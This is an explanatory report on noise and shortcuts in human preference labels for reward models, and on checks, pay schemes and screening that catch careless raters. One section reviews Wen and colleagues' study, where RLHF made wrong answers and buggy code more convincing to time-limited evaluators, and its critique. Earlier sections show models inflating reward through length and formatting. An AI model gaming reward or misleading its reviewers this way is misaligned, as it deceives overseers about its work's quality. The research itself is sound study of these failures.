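AlpacaFarm also gives some evidence about reinforcement learning. Its language model won 44% of human comparisons against an OpenAI model before PPO, 43% after PPO on noisy simulated labels, and 50% after PPO on consistent labels from GPT-4. The random label flips may not explain the whole difference, because the noisy labels also came from a mixture of simulated raters with different preferences. The version trained on real human labels won 55%, even though those labels varied considerably, so the amount of noise alone doesn't determine how useful labels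 are.

A larger experiment suggests that more labels can keep helping despite many errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels and tested best-of-n selection from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also ran a noisy version on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones.

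The best achievable quality rose very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, both with and without the noise. On this curve, going from 600 labels to about 10,000 brings half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. The fit was slightly looser with noisy labels, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more labels for the errors to average out.

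The errors could still have done harm despite the similar curves, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height and steepness of each curve separately. Two curves can therefore have the same shape while one stays well below the other. Their noise also followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which puts most errors on close pairs and leaves the better answer more likely to win each comparison.

### Why some papers find robustness and others fragility

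Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, call preference datasets "extremely noise invariant". They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and concluded that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped. Gao and colleagues, however, found that performance can be "highly sensitive" to the flip rate. Both descriptions fit the evidence because the two groups measured different things.

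Shen and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, or how often a reward model ranked two answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it doesn't change when the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.10. With unlimited labels and direct comparisons, accuracy would stay flat up to a flip rate of 50% and then collapse. They found the shrinkage in the models' predicted probabilities, which bunched around 50% as the researchers flipped more labels.

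On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the flips even made those probabilities more trustworthy. Flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels was probably overconfident, and training on the flipped labels reduced this overconfidence.

The results at a 30% flip rate are also less reassuring than the conclusion suggests. The reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their original accuracy, but guessing would also keep a large share of it. If a model trained without the flips is right 70% of the time, guessing keeps 71% of that accuracy. A model that keeps 78.9% is right only 55% of the time, so it has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 95.4% has lost only about a sixth of that advantage.

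Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on summaries and helpful dialogue, with labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model. To measure the quality of the trained model's answers, they counted how often the same reward model scored them higher than the answers the language model gave before DPO.

At flip rates below 30%, raising the flip rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Part of the reason is that the number of labels needed to compensate quadruples between flip rates of 30% and 40%, and quadruples again by 45%. Training still improved the answers at a flip rate of 45%, but made them worse at 50%.

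Other tests of accuracy fall between the two descriptions. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on Anthropic's data, had an accuracy of 63.3% with no added flips, 62.9% at a flip rate of 20% and 57.0% at 40%. The model would look robust in a test that stopped at 20%, but by 40% it had lost almost half its advantage over guessing. *PaTaRM* (2025) describes a steadier decline for an ordinary reward model, starting at flip rates of 10 to 20% and reaching chance at 50%.

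The pattern of the flips also matters, because errors that follow a pattern can teach the model a false rule, whereas uniform random errors mostly weaken a true one. *Learning Where It Matters* also tested flips that depended on the answers' length, and accuracy fell to 51.7% when only 10% of the labels were wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes DPO and a related method as fragile, after tests in which the chance of a flip depended on the pair.

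It is unclear whether larger models tolerate errors better. In Wu's experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model kept its margin through about twice as many flips as the much smaller one. Im and Li likewise found that Llama-3.1-8B was more robust than a 3-billion-parameter version, and that a version already trained to follow instructions was the most robust. Wu speculates that still larger models may tolerate more errors but may also learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage.

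In Shen and colleagues' experiments, larger models did not consistently tolerate random errors better. With 30% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped, Llama2-7B kept 78.9% of its accuracy, while models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters kept 88.6% and 90.1%. Larger models may memorize individual wrong labels more easily, but the experiment didn't test this. The chat version of the same 7-billion-parameter model kept 92.7%, but it had already been trained on part of Anthropic's data. According to Wu, commercial reward models typically have between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, so the largest models in these experiments are at the bottom of that range.

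## What reward models learn when raters use shortcuts

When raters choose at random, they favour neither answer, so their errors cancel out as labels accumulate. But a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, favours the same kind of answer every time, so a reward model learns it more reliably as the number of labels grows.

### When a worse but longer answer wins

Suppose 30% of labels come from raters who always pick the longer answer, and the other 70% come from careful raters who don't care about length. If a share p of the careful raters prefers the better answer, then

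better answer's share of labels if it is shorter = 0.7 × p

better answer's share of labels if it is longer = 0.7 × p + 0.3

If 70% of raters are careful and the rest always pick the longer answer, a better but shorter answer wins a majority only when more than about 71% of the careful raters prefer it (0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71).

| Careful raters who prefer the better answer | Its share of labels if it is shorter | Its share if it is longer | Its share if the 30% flip coins instead |
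|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 72% | 57% |
| 70% | 49% | 79% | 64% |
| 90% | 63% | 93% | 78% |
| 100% | 70% | 100% | 85% |

In the first row, collecting more labels makes the result worse. The shorter and better answer has a 21% chance of winning the majority with 25 labels, 5% with 101, and less than 0.1% with 401. If the raters who use the shortcut chose at random instead, the chance would rise from 76% to 92% and then to more than 99%.

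When two answers are equally good, raters choose the longer one 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward model score gap of ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62. A language model trained on these scores can gain that 0.62 just by writing longer answers, which is usually easier than making them more accurate.

The labels would look the same if 30% of raters read everything and preferred more detail. Shortcuts can also bias labels in ways unrelated to style. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores. If low effort caused this, a reward model trained on their scores would be too lenient, and more labels wouldn't correct it.

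### Length in the labels and in the scores

Human raters favour longer answers, but often only slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, in which raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If careful raters were indifferent to length, about 11% of labels would have to come from people who always picked the longer answer to produce that rate. The share would be lower if careful raters liked longer answers for good reasons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an even smaller difference, with chosen answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

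Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT and two other datasets, then used each reward model to train a language model with PPO. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared the scores within each group before and after PPO.

| Dataset and source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between score and length | Share of the score gain not explained by length |
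|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack, votes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) after PPO training, and nearly all of the score gain came from the extra length. Only about 2% came from anything else, though this estimate is rough because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, answer lengths before and after PPO overlapped more, and the share of the gain not due to length was 15%.

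WebGPT's labels had the weakest preference for length, but its reward model's scores followed length most closely. So a reward model's length bias is a poor measure of how many raters used the shortcut. The WebGPT reward model was right on only 61.5% of test pairs, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. Length is easy to measure and slightly predictive of the labels, so it can dominate the scores when subtler differences are hard to learn. This could happen even if every rater read carefully, as long as the better answers tended to be longer.

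Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward based only on length. Simulated raters preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO, though the researchers warn that these raters may themselves favour length. They also weakened the reward model's length bias by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer belonged to a different question. This cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%.

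These results are for reward models from 2023, and later ones vary more. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between an answer's length and its score. Its reward model picked the longest of five answers for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). One model from 2023 favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

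Reducing length bias can create other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can shift training towards other superficial features. It also cites earlier work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests for these biases using Arena votes in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that prefers the longer answer in these pairs may be biased. But a visitor who clicked at random would have picked the shorter answer half the time, so some of the test's votes are probably wrong.

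It is less clear that longer answers hide errors from people. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants evaluated short, medium and long answers from a model, some of which were wrong. They did best with medium-length answers. When the answer was wrong, they responded correctly only about 25% to 54% of the time, depending on its length. That pattern does not fit a simple rule that more text makes people less critical.

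### Lists, bold text and emojis

A rater can notice formatting without reading a word, which makes it a plausible shortcut. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting features in answers that won and lost comparisons. Visitors to Arena had judged one set of answers, and GPT-4 had judged another:

| Feature | Arena visitors: winning answers | Arena visitors: losing answers | GPT-4: winning answers | GPT-4: losing answers |
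|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both people and GPT-4 favour longer answers, bold text and lists, but that only GPT-4 favours emojis. The human figures for emojis differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The table can't show that formatting caused any of the votes, because the answers came from different models, and better models may use more lists.

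In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of reward models and AI judges.

The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time. Their choices on these pairs differed from the human majority's only about 15% of the time, so people must have liked most of the lists too, perhaps because they were easier to read. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time. Across all the features, exaggeration had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' choices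 (0.36).

The reward models therefore favoured some features that people disliked when comparing otherwise similar answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer had a list, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. By the same calculation as for length, the preference for lists could arise if 31% of labels followed a "choose the list" rule. It could also arise if careful raters liked lists, or if better answers used lists more often. The training data also combined several datasets, and some of the labels didn't come from people.

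Even a small share of biased labels can teach a reward model to favour a format. Zhang and colleagues took a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair containing a list. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

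This is close to a worst case. The training data contained no other lists, so no other pairs contradicted the added ones, and the format was the only difference that could explain their labels. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other pairs would contain lists, and many of their labels would favor the response without a list. The same 0.7% would probably have a much smaller effect.

Further training can amplify a format bias. When Zhang and colleagues used a biased reward model to train a language model, the share of answers with bold text and lists rose. It rose more when the language model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score, as in PPO, than when it trained on one fixed batch. Neither study compares hurried raters with careful ones, so the link between low effort and a preference for lists is an inference.

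### Training on the first half of each answer

If raters judge answers by their openings, the endings should have little effect on the labels. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the ends off the answers in several preference datasets and trained reward models on what remained. They measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

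| Training data and source of labels | Full answers | First half | First 40% | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, mixed | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow, mixed | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP, votes on Reddit comments | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Reward models trained on only the first half of each answer matched or beat those trained on full answers on three datasets and nearly matched them on the fourth. DPO gave a similar result. A language model's length-adjusted win rate against a standard opponent rose from 21.5% to 24.9% after training on full answers and to 25.2% after training on first halves. Training on first quarters produced no gain.

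One explanation is that raters stopped reading early. PreferRead's raters did skip more words towards the end of an answer. Another is that the opening is a good guide to the rest. Qi and colleagues give the example of two answers to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Each states its conclusion in the first sentence, so a careful reader who finishes both will make the same choice as someone who reads only their first sentences.

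Results on UltraFeedback support the second explanation. GPT-4 labelled the dataset after receiving every answer in full, yet cutting the answers in half reduced performance by only 0.6 points. In a separate test on the same dataset, reward models agreed with GPT-4's labels 88% of the time when trained on full answers and 79.5% when trained on the first fifth of each answer. An AI judge may also give too much weight to openings, but human fatigue cannot have caused this result.

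A simple calculation also shows why the first half of each answer should be nearly enough to pick the better one. Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of the quality of its two halves, which are equally important and each follow a bell curve. Even if the halves are unrelated, the answer with the better first half is better overall in 75% of pairs. If their quality has a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 85%. Most of the reward models in the table were right less than 76% of the time, so they could have reached that accuracy without the second halves.

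The researchers kept the same percentage of each answer when truncating, so the longer answer in a pair stayed longer. A reward model could therefore have learned to favour length from the truncated data too.

The overall scores also hide large changes in individual categories. On Skywork, training on the first 40% lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. On RLHFlow, training on first halves raised reasoning accuracy by 24 points. Removing distracting text seems unlikely to help that much, and some of these changes may come from differences between training runs.

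The experiment is therefore weak evidence that raters skimmed. To test that directly, researchers would need to take pairs in which the ending reverses the impression left by the opening and check whether the original labels match the choices of people who read to the end.

### Models trained to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues ran two reading experiments and one programming experiment, and found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time. But the three- and ten-minute limits applied to the people who evaluated the models, not to the source of the training rewards.

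In one reading experiment, the reward model learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit. In the other, the reward model learned from 38,716 Arena comparisons by voters who had no deadline but may not have been careful. So the results can't show that hurried labels caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the reading experiments. They found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

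Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used Arena votes, but gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so they didn't test whether people would still find the new model's wrong answers more convincing.

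Wen and colleagues responded in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. On that reading, the experiment shows what could happen if raters never opened the source and judged only how convincing an argument sounded. That shortcut is much more extreme than skimming, and the researchers imposed it on the reward model instead of observing it in raters.

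The reward in the programming experiment was based more closely on what people did. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that programmers checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This reward correlated with the programmers' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two programmers' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between the verdicts and actual correctness.

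After the model was trained, the share of programs that programmers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although correctness had barely improved. The programmers' overall error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, approval of wrong programs rose much less.

Here the researchers observed a shortcut, built a reward from it and showed that a language model learned to exploit it. But they chose the reward themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model would learn the same shortcut from human labels. The habit of writing two or three simple tests may also be a sensible way to use ten minutes rather than a sign of low effort. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the problem descriptions here were also cut off because they were too long for the limit. They did not rerun the training, but said they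 would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

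## Checks, pay and task design that catch or deter careless rating

Buying more labels doesn't cancel out the errors raters make by following a shortcut, so a developer has good reason to catch or deter careless rating while still collecting labels. The usual methods are to have an expert review some labels, show some pairs twice, hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, and look for raters who work implausibly fast. The main difficulty in applying these methods to preferences, described in *Users as Annotators* (2025), is that a correct label often doesn't exist.

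Researchers have tested few of these methods on preference pairs. They have compared expert review with repeated pairs only by calculation, and have compared gold questions with attention checks in one small experiment. Researchers use most other measures because they are customary, and many don't report using any. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveyed papers in which people evaluated long texts and found that only 6% filtered out poor data, for example with attention checks, and 22% described procedures for ensuring quality. Developers can also report little. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI chose its raters in 2022 but found no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

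### Expert review

In an expert review, a senior rater or manager judges a random sample of one rater's pairs, and the company measures how often the two agree. This can expose random clicking, shortcuts and misread instructions. But it also counts honest differences of taste against the rater, and it takes up the time of the project's most expensive people.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one whose care rate is 0.8 or 0.9. They based this on the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one that used the exact share of careful people who would choose each answer. On three datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), the expert would need to inspect about 100 to 500 labels per rater to make errors reasonably rare. On Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner, the expert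 would need far fewer.

If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company reviews every rater weekly, experts would have to judge a few hundred pairs per rater. Liu and colleagues point out that the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the experts.

Real reviews would need even more labels, because an expert supplies only their own choice, not the split among careful people. If careful raters and the expert each have a 75% chance of choosing the more popular answer, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs agrees 60% of the time. By a rough calculation, telling these two raters apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other takes about 4,100 inspected labels.

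Inspection works better when there is evidence to check a label against. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, checked a random 20% of each batch of ratings against the video. If more than 10% of the inspected ratings were wrong, a different rater redid the whole batch. A batch of 100 ratings with 20 wrong would still pass this inspection about 18% of the time.

### Repeated pairs

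A company can instead show raters some pairs they have already rated and check whether they make the same choices. Each check requires one ordinary label and doesn't penalize raters whose tastes are unusual but stable.

By Liu and colleagues' analysis, repeated pairs do better than expert review when 1 − δ is at least as large as c. Here δ measures how much a careful rater wavers, and c measures how closely careful raters match the expert, averaged over the pairs. In plain terms, repeated pairs do better when a careful rater matches their own earlier choice more often than they match the expert. The difference can be large:

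| Check | Fully attentive rater matches | Rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs matches | Checks needed for 5% error each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, pairs that split careful people 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60% | about 4,100 |
| Expert review, pairs that split careful people 90 to 10 | 82% | 76% | about 440 |
| Repeated pairs, careful rater repeats 99% of choices | 99% | 89% | about 60 |
| Repeated pairs, careful rater repeats 90% of choices | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
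| Repeated pairs, careful rater repeats 68% of choices | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |

The figures for repeated pairs hold only if a rater who guesses on a pair also guesses when it is shown again. If attention lapses independently each time, a careless rater contradicts themselves more often, and the number of checks needed falls from 200 to about 70.

Liu and colleagues consider this condition natural, but whether it holds depends on why careful people split over a pair. If 75% of careful people always choose answer A and the rest always choose B, each of them repeats their own choice every time, but two of them picked at random agree only 62.5% of the time. Repeated pairs are then a much better check than expert labels. But if every careful person wavers, choosing A 75% of the time, they also repeat their own choice only 62.5% of the time. The company then learns no more from a rater's second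 label than from an expert's label. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same raters.

For a repeat test, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, chosen at random, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that raters don't just remember their answers. Ideally, the repeats should come in a different session. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

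That plan gives each rater 100 repeats, which is enough to identify a careless rater if careful ones rarely change their answers. It works less well on crowdsourcing sites, where many people label only a few pairs. At the same rate, someone who labels 40 pairs would get two repeats.

Repeating items also doesn't reveal shortcuts or misunderstandings that a rater applies consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues propose adding reworded versions of some items to catch more of these problems. For the most important datasets, they suggest having raters redo 20 to 30% of their items after a week or two and interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they decide. They estimate that this roughly doubles the cost of labelling.

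### Gold questions and attention checks

Gold questions are pairs for which the company already knows which response is better, so it can check raters without consulting an expert or showing the same pair twice. That judgment has to be nearly certain, or a rater's wrong choice could be an honest opinion. Gold questions also have to look like the other pairs, or raters will concentrate on them and relax on the rest.

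In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues propose using a reward model to find pairs of answers that can serve as gold questions. The reward model scores both answers in every pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability p that people prefer the first answer. The pair's certainty is 2 × |p − 1/2|, which is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The company keeps the pairs with the highest certainty, and people can then remove any that look doubtful. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can learn to recognize a small set.

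They checked the idea on six preference datasets. In most of them, on the tenth of pairs where the reward model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the chosen pairs have clear winners, though the labels in one of the six datasets came from GPT-4. The gold questions could still be biased. A reward model that scores long answers too highly will be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer looks better, and a rater who always picks the longer answer would do well on the test.

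Liu and colleagues also compared gold questions with attention checks in an experiment on Prolific. They recruited 90 raters and asked each to choose the safer answer in nine pairs. For 45 raters, two of the pairs were gold questions on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence telling them which answer to select. Everyone was eligible for a bonus worth half the base payment if they got both right. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs:

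| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated better raters from worse ones by a wider margin than the instructed clicks did. This makes sense, because someone can notice an instruction to click "Response 2" without comparing the answers. But the evidence is weak, because with seven pairs per rater, the 4.1-point difference between the two margins is less than a third of a pair per person, and chance could easily produce it in a sample this small.

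Liu and colleagues suggest that the gold questions also influenced raters' behavior more strongly. The gaps can't show this because they measure how well each check sorted the raters, not whether it made them more careful.

Two questions are also too few to judge an individual. A rater with a care rate of 0.6 gets 80% of clear-cut pairs right, so they would pass both questions 64% of the time. Raters who failed still got more than 80% of the other pairs right, so discarding their work would lose mostly correct labels.

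More seriously, these questions test only easy pairs. A probability of 99.99% corresponds to a score gap of 9.2. In the blurring model, a skimmer who perceives only half of that gap still chooses correctly 99% of the time. Gold questions chosen this way can therefore catch people who click without looking, but hardly anyone who skims.

The experiment couldn't have revealed this problem, because the other seven pairs were also clear-cut. A reward model had given the recorded choice in each of them a probability above 90%.

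The correct answer to a gold question can be certain without being easy to spot. A developer could plant a serious error in the last paragraph of a good answer and pair the altered version with the original, to catch raters who stop reading halfway. Writing such pairs takes more work than using a reward model to pick obvious ones, and Liu and colleagues did not test them.

Some projects use even easier questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which raters chose among four answers. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks contained only one answer relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other three answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed at least twice and held back each group of 500 raters until it had passed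 85% of the tests.

A rater who clicked at random would fail three-quarters of these tests. But each rater did only ten training tasks, with about one test among them, so the two-failure rule probably caught few people during training. During the main collection, the researchers relied on written reasons instead. Over the whole project they removed more than 350 raters for failing several quality or performance checks, and the final dataset includes about 3,600 raters.

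### Flags for speed and reading

Many projects look for raters who finish too quickly. This takes almost no extra work, because the software already records the time. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compared AI answers for leaks of private information, and the researchers removed clearly rushed cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast raters before excluding anyone, which seems wise because reading speeds vary so much.

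A minimum time per comparison can catch only extreme cases of careless rating. Two 250-word answers take about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace and 50 seconds at 600 words a minute. If the company flags anyone who takes less than 50 seconds, a rater who reads half of each answer at an ordinary pace will take about 62 seconds and pass. A rater who checks their phone for a minute and then clicks at random will also pass.

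Companies could also flag raters who uncover too few words on a blurred page like the one in PreferRead. But in PreferRead, how much text raters uncovered had almost no relation to agreement, so a strict cut-off would have removed many people for no clear gain.

Time checks can also screen out slow raters. OpenAI's summarization project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), required new raters to reach a minimum speed as well as a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. It paid by the hour, so slow raters cost more per label. The speed requirement may have been mild, but it gave candidates a reason to hurry.

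Removing fast raters and those who fail gold questions doesn't guarantee reliable labels. For *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025), crowd workers labelled whether television guests agreed with each other. The researchers used both checks and removed 12% of submissions, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.30. One researcher then found that workers often counted "mm-hm" and "yeah" as agreement, though the task was meant to capture only real agreement with a position. Even attentive workers could make this mistake, and only a gold question about "mm-hm" would have caught it.

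### Bonuses that depend on checks

Raters have little reason to care about a check unless their pay or future work depends on it. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model this as a contract between a company and a rater. The company announces how it will pay, the rater decides how careful to be, and the company sees only the results of n checks. The model assumes that more care takes more effort and that raters dislike risk, so they would rather have a certain $10 than an even chance of $20 or nothing.

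The simplest contract is a bonus for passing. Suppose a company hides 100 gold questions among a rater's pairs and pays $10 to anyone who gets at least 90 right. Alternatively, it could pay 20 cents for each correct answer above 50. If careful raters never miss a gold question, the expected bonuses are:

| Care rate | Correct gold questions | Chance of passing | Expected pass-or-fail bonus | Expected bonus that rises with quality |
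|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% | 10% | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 58% | $5.80 | $8.00 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 99% | $9.90 | $9.00 |
| 0.98 | 99% | almost 100% | $10.00 | $9.80 |

With the pass-or-fail bonus, a rater who raises their care rate from 0.80 to 0.90 can expect to earn $4.10 more. Going from 0.90 to 0.98 adds only 10 cents, so a rater who responds to the money will stop at around 0.90. The other contract pays 80 cents more for going from 0.90 to 0.98.

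The more gold questions there are, the closer a rater can safely aim to the pass mark. With thousands of them, luck hardly matters, and someone whose accuracy is slightly above the mark is almost certain to pass. The rater can therefore ease off until the effort saved is no longer worth the added risk of failing. The company can get more care by raising the mark, but the rater will settle just above the new one. Some people who work as hard as the company wants will still miss the bonus through bad luck, and raters who dislike risk need higher pay to accept that.

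When pay rises steadily with measured quality, raters have no pass mark at which they can stop trying harder, and luck changes their pay only slightly. Liu and colleagues compared this contract and a pass-or-fail bonus with an ideal contract in which the company could see the care rate directly. With n checks, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n for steadily rising pay and to 1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus. A company that starts with 100 checks and wants to cut its loss to a tenth needs 1,000 checks with rising pay and about 5,400 with a pass-or-fail bonus. They also proved that no other contract can reduce the loss faster than 1/n.

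These results depend on how raters behave. If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, the company could set the pass mark between two of them, and the loss from a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink much faster as checks are added. If raters didn't mind risk, steadily rising pay would work perfectly with a single check. The proofs concern how fast the loss shrinks, so they don't show which contract is better when there are few checks.

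Better checks can motivate careful rating with smaller bonuses. In the version where raters don't mind risk, the bonus needed for each passed check is inversely proportional to how closely the check tracks care. It must be almost four times as large for expert review of pairs that split careful people 75 to 25 as for repeated pairs on which a careful rater makes the same choice 99% of the time. Larger bonuses make a rater's income depend more on luck.

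No experiment has compared these contracts on preference pairs. Liu and colleagues illustrated them with simulations in which careful raters repeated 99% of their choices, a higher rate than any test of real raters has found. Everyone in the Prolific experiment received the same bonus offer, so its results can't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

The model also assumes that raters can change only how careful they are, but in practice they can also change how they choose. If the bonus depends on repeat agreement, a rater can earn all of it by always picking the longer answer, so the bonus would encourage that shortcut. Gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse would remove the shortcut's advantage, provided raters can't recognize them.

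### Screening raters before they start

Developers can also screen raters before they start work. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' sensitive-content flags and answer rankings with their own. They also graded candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts and asked candidates for which groups they felt able to identify sensitive content. They set flexible cut-offs of 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

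A 75% cut-off is demanding for a matter of taste, since even the researchers on OpenAI's summaries project agreed only 73% of the time. Screening for agreement removes careless candidates, but it also favours people who share the researchers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test whether screening made raters more careful, and their unscreened raters agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did.

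For AlpacaFarm, five of the researchers labelled the same pairs of responses and kept 25 on which most of them agreed. Dubois and colleagues then tested candidate raters on those pairs and hired the 16 who best matched the researchers' choices. A candidate who would agree with the researchers 75% of the time in the long run could score anywhere from about 15 to 23 out of 25, so luck probably decided some of the hires.

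The project kept checking its raters by comparing their labels with GPT-4's, and it dropped one clear outlier who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, the rate random clicking would produce. But a developer who uses an AI judge to remove milder outliers will end up with raters who resemble the judge, and will then overestimate how well the judge matches people.

A good record on other tasks is a weak screen against careless raters. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a survey about fairness, required Mechanical Turk workers to have completed at least 5,000 tasks with 95% of them accepted, but only 140 of the first 500 submissions were usable. The researchers then added an entry test of two multiple-choice questions, and responses came in much more slowly.

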